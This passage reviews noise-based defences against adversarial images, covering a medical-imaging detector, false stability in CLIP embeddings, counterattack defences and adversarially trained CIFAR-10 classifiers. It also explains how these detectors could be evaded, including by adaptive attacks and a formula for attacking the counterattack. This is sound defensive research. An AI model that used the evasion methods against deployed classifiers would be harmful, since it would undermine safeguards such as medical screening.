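Noise shifts the log-odds of the last scan by 5.0, more than twice the shift for the scan above it. The last scan would therefore be more suspicious under the log-odds test, but it passes the medical test because p barely changes.

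### How much the medical results prove

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested the detector on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans, and retinal photographs. They used three networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each row of the table gives the average result across the nine combinations of network and dataset.

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
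| FGSM | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| BIM | 95.1% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 2.5% |

The individual detection rates range from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain scans. The 99.8% in the abstract seems to be this single best result.

The results look strong, but the attacks were the easiest kind for a noise test to detect. BIM, PGD and DeepFool all stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so the PGD in this table differs from standard PGD, which uses all its steps. Only FGSM, which takes a single step, had no such rule, and it had the lowest average detection rate by a small margin.

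Stopping an attack early can leave the classifier's output close to 0.5, so a hospital could flag many such scans without adding any noise, because the classifier was unsure. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska compared their method with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an image's features are, and found theirs more accurate. They do not report a comparison with a simple confidence limit.

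The selection of images also helped. The main results exclude images that the classifier had mislabelled and attacks that had failed. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they don't change the diagnosis. Removing mislabelled images is harder to defend, because a hospital doesn't know which ones they are.

In a separate experiment on chest X-rays, with a threshold chosen by hand, the results depended heavily on which images were counted. The detector flagged 98.0% of attacked and 1.8% of clean images when the classifier's original output was within 0.2 of the correct answer. With all 624 test images and the failed attacks included, it flagged 86.1% and 3.0%. Selecting the images for the first pair of figures requires knowing both the unattacked scan and the correct diagnosis.

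The paper's explanation of why noise works contains an error too. It reports that adding noise to a clean image gives a mean squared error of 0.001, while adding the same noise to an FGSM perturbation gives 0.225, and infers that noise disrupts the perturbation far more than the image. But the difference before and after is the noise η in both cases:

(x + η) − x = (δ + η) − δ = η

The two errors should therefore be equal. The larger one probably comes from rescaling, since the accompanying pictures show the perturbations multiplied by 30. Adding the noise leaves the perturbation δ in the image, although the noise is large relative to δ. Whether δ still fools the network depends on the network and on how the attacker chose δ.

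Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's advantages, arguing that it is difficult to make an attack resistant to noise. They did not try to make one, though other researchers had done so with EOT in 2017, OptMargin in 2018 and logit matching in 2020. A simpler change, removing the rule that stops PGD early, would probably defeat many of the tests, because the output would saturate as in the last row of the invented example.

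### Adversarial images that are too stable

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that PGD can make images unusually stable, even though it isn't designed to. They studied CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Its vision encoder f turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for captions such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP assigns the label whose caption has the embedding most similar to the image's.

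They measured how far random noise n moves the embedding, relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Each noise value is drawn uniformly from the range −ε_n to +ε_n. Xing and colleagues compared benign images with images from a ten-step PGD attack limited to 1/255 on 16 datasets, averaging τ over 100 images per dataset. The adversarial embeddings moved unusually little under noise of 1/255 or 4/255, which they call "false stability", but disproportionately far under stronger noise.

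For small noise, the shift in the embedding is approximately J·n, where J is the Jacobian of the embedding with respect to the pixels. The average squared shift is then

E‖J·n‖² = (ε_n² / 3) · (sum of the squares of all entries of J)

So an image is falsely stable if the entries of J are unusually small there, relative to the length of the embedding.

Xing and colleagues argue that PGD follows the direction in which the embedding responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This doesn't fully explain the result, because random noise also has only a tiny component in any one direction around a benign image, and a strong response in one direction would make the sum of squares larger.

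A more plausible explanation is that PGD ends on a plateau of the loss. The attack keeps moving the image as long as the loss rises, and after many steps it can reach a region where the loss is nearly flat. Weak noise changes little there, while strong noise can push the image off the plateau. This fits both halves of the finding, but it isn't a proof either, since a flat loss restricts the embedding's movement only in the direction that affects the loss.

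A detector that flags only large responses fails when there is false stability. Suppose benign images have an average τ of 0.15, adversarial ones have 0.08, and the detector flags anything above 0.20. It will flag some benign images and almost no adversarial ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the detector would flag most benign images before it flagged many adversarial ones.

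The defender could flag unusually small responses instead, but would then miss fragile attacks that stop at the boundary. A detector with an upper and a lower limit could catch both kinds, but it would raise false alarms at both ends, and an attacker could aim for a response between the limits, where the benign images are.

### Using false stability as a defence

Xing and colleagues use the lower limit to decide when to intervene. Their defence adds noise of up to 4/255 to each image and computes τ. If τ is at least 0.2, CLIP classifies the noisy image. Otherwise the defence runs a "counterattack", a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, and CLIP classifies the resulting image.

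The threshold controls a trade-off between accuracy on attacked and clean images. These averages over 16 datasets are for PGD at 1/255, with two counterattack steps:

| Threshold for τ | Accuracy, attacked images | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.3 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.4 | 44.5% | 47.8% |

A threshold of 0.2 recovers most of the possible gain with only a small loss, so τ provides useful information about this attack. τ is less reliable on some datasets. On ImageNet, the same threshold lowered clean accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%, which means many clean images were also stable enough to trigger harmful counterattacks. When the attacker's limit rose to 4/255 and the defence used five steps, average accuracy on attacked images was 20.6%.

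The attacker in these experiments knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent defences of this kind, and they write one out. The attacker approximates the counterattack by a single step,

φ(x) = x + n + α · ∇‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖

where α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the noise n. The attacker then uses PGD to maximise the classification loss of φ(x) instead of x. They say that this may break the defence, but give no results. The attacker could also add a term that raises τ above 0.2, which would switch the counterattack off. CLIP would then classify the image with only weak noise added, and such noise alone raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to just 3.9%.

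*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) builds on the same idea. It measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its noisy copies, and uses the result to set the strength of the counterattack.

### Strong noise reverses the order

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured CLIP's response over a wider range of noise. At low strengths, adversarial embeddings moved slightly less than benign ones, but as the noise grew they eventually moved much farther. The pattern held for uniform and Gaussian noise, for changes in colour and geometry, and for attack limits of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Their measure doesn't divide by the length of the embedding, so the false stability at low strengths isn't merely a result of adversarial embeddings being longer.

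Strong noise separates adversarial images from clean ones much better than weak noise does. Malik and colleagues found that it also moves adversarial embeddings close to those of noisy clean images. This suggests that strong noise cancels most of the attack's effect, in which case the size of the shift roughly measures how far the attack had moved the embedding. An attacker could reduce the shift by moving the embedding only as far as the wrong label requires, much as logit matching avoids excessive confidence.

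They use the measurement as a gate, applying an existing defence only if strong noise moves the embedding unusually far. With 100-step PGD at 4/255, the gate raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy on eight datasets from 65.7% to 71.4% for the counterattack of Xing and colleagues. For plain random noise at a strength of 48/255, the average was 63.0% when the noise was applied to every image and 66.6% with the gate.

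A designer therefore can't assume that adversarial images respond to noise more strongly than natural ones, or less strongly, because even for the same PGD images this depends on how strong the noise is. These measurements are of CLIP's embeddings, and ordinary classifiers may behave differently. Roth and colleagues had found that in CIFAR-10 networks, noise moved the features of adversarial images farther than those of natural images.

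### Adversarially trained classifiers

Xing and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), who reported in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that small random noise often undoes adversarial attacks. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues found large differences between the nine attacks they tested, mainly on adversarially trained classifiers.

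The next table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images before and after adding random noise. Both the attack and the noise were limited to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square and RayS are black-box attacks that stop querying once they succeed.

| Images | Standard network, before / after noise | TRADES network, before / after noise |
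|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% / 91.3% | 84.9% / 84.7% |
| PGD | 0.0% / 0.0% | 55.8% / 56.0% |
| CW | 0.0% / 16.0% | 54.5% / 58.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% / 74.6% | 58.2% / 65.5% |
| Square | 0.4% / 56.4% | 59.5% / 67.8% |
| RayS | 0.0% / 79.2% | 59.7% / 71.3% |
| FAB | 0.0% / 84.4% | 53.6% / 69.3% |

On both networks, noise undid many of the attacks that stop near the boundary but almost none of the PGD attacks. The PGD row is thus consistent with false stability. Wu and colleagues also attribute the fragility of the other attacks to their search for small perturbations or few queries, which leaves them too close to the boundary.

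The noise did not help against an attacker who can choose among attacks. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if any of the nine attacks succeeded, the TRADES network's accuracy was 53.1% without noise and 53.0% with it.

They then replaced the random noise with a perturbation that raises the loss for all ten classes at once. Adversarial training makes the loss surface smoother around the true class, so the loss should rise more for the wrong classes. This raised the worst-case accuracy to 56.2%, a modest gain over random noise on the same adversarial images.

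These experiments measure whether noise restores the correct label, which is a stricter condition than detection because a detector could register a shift in the logits even if the label stayed wrong. But adversarial training also weakens the signals such a detector would use. Xing and colleagues found that adversarially finetuned versions of CLIP responded orders of magnitude less to noise. When they combined their defence with these models, they still had to compute τ with the original encoder. Malik and colleagues report that the difference between adversarial and benign images under strong noise largely disappears in adversarially trained models.

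The log-odds test divides each shift by the standard deviation for benign images, so its scores would stay the same if adversarial and benign responses both shrank by a factor of ten. The test would become less accurate if the two kinds of image differed less relative to that standard deviation, as the CLIP measurements suggest.

On the other hand, an attacker would find it harder to match another class's logits on an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues left open which effect would matter more for the log-odds test. The later experiments don't settle this, because Wu and colleagues measured labels and the two CLIP studies measured embeddings. Answering the question directly would require calibrating the log-odds test on an adversarially trained classifier and attacking it with the objective Tramèr and colleagues suggested, which limits only the wrong class's lead.
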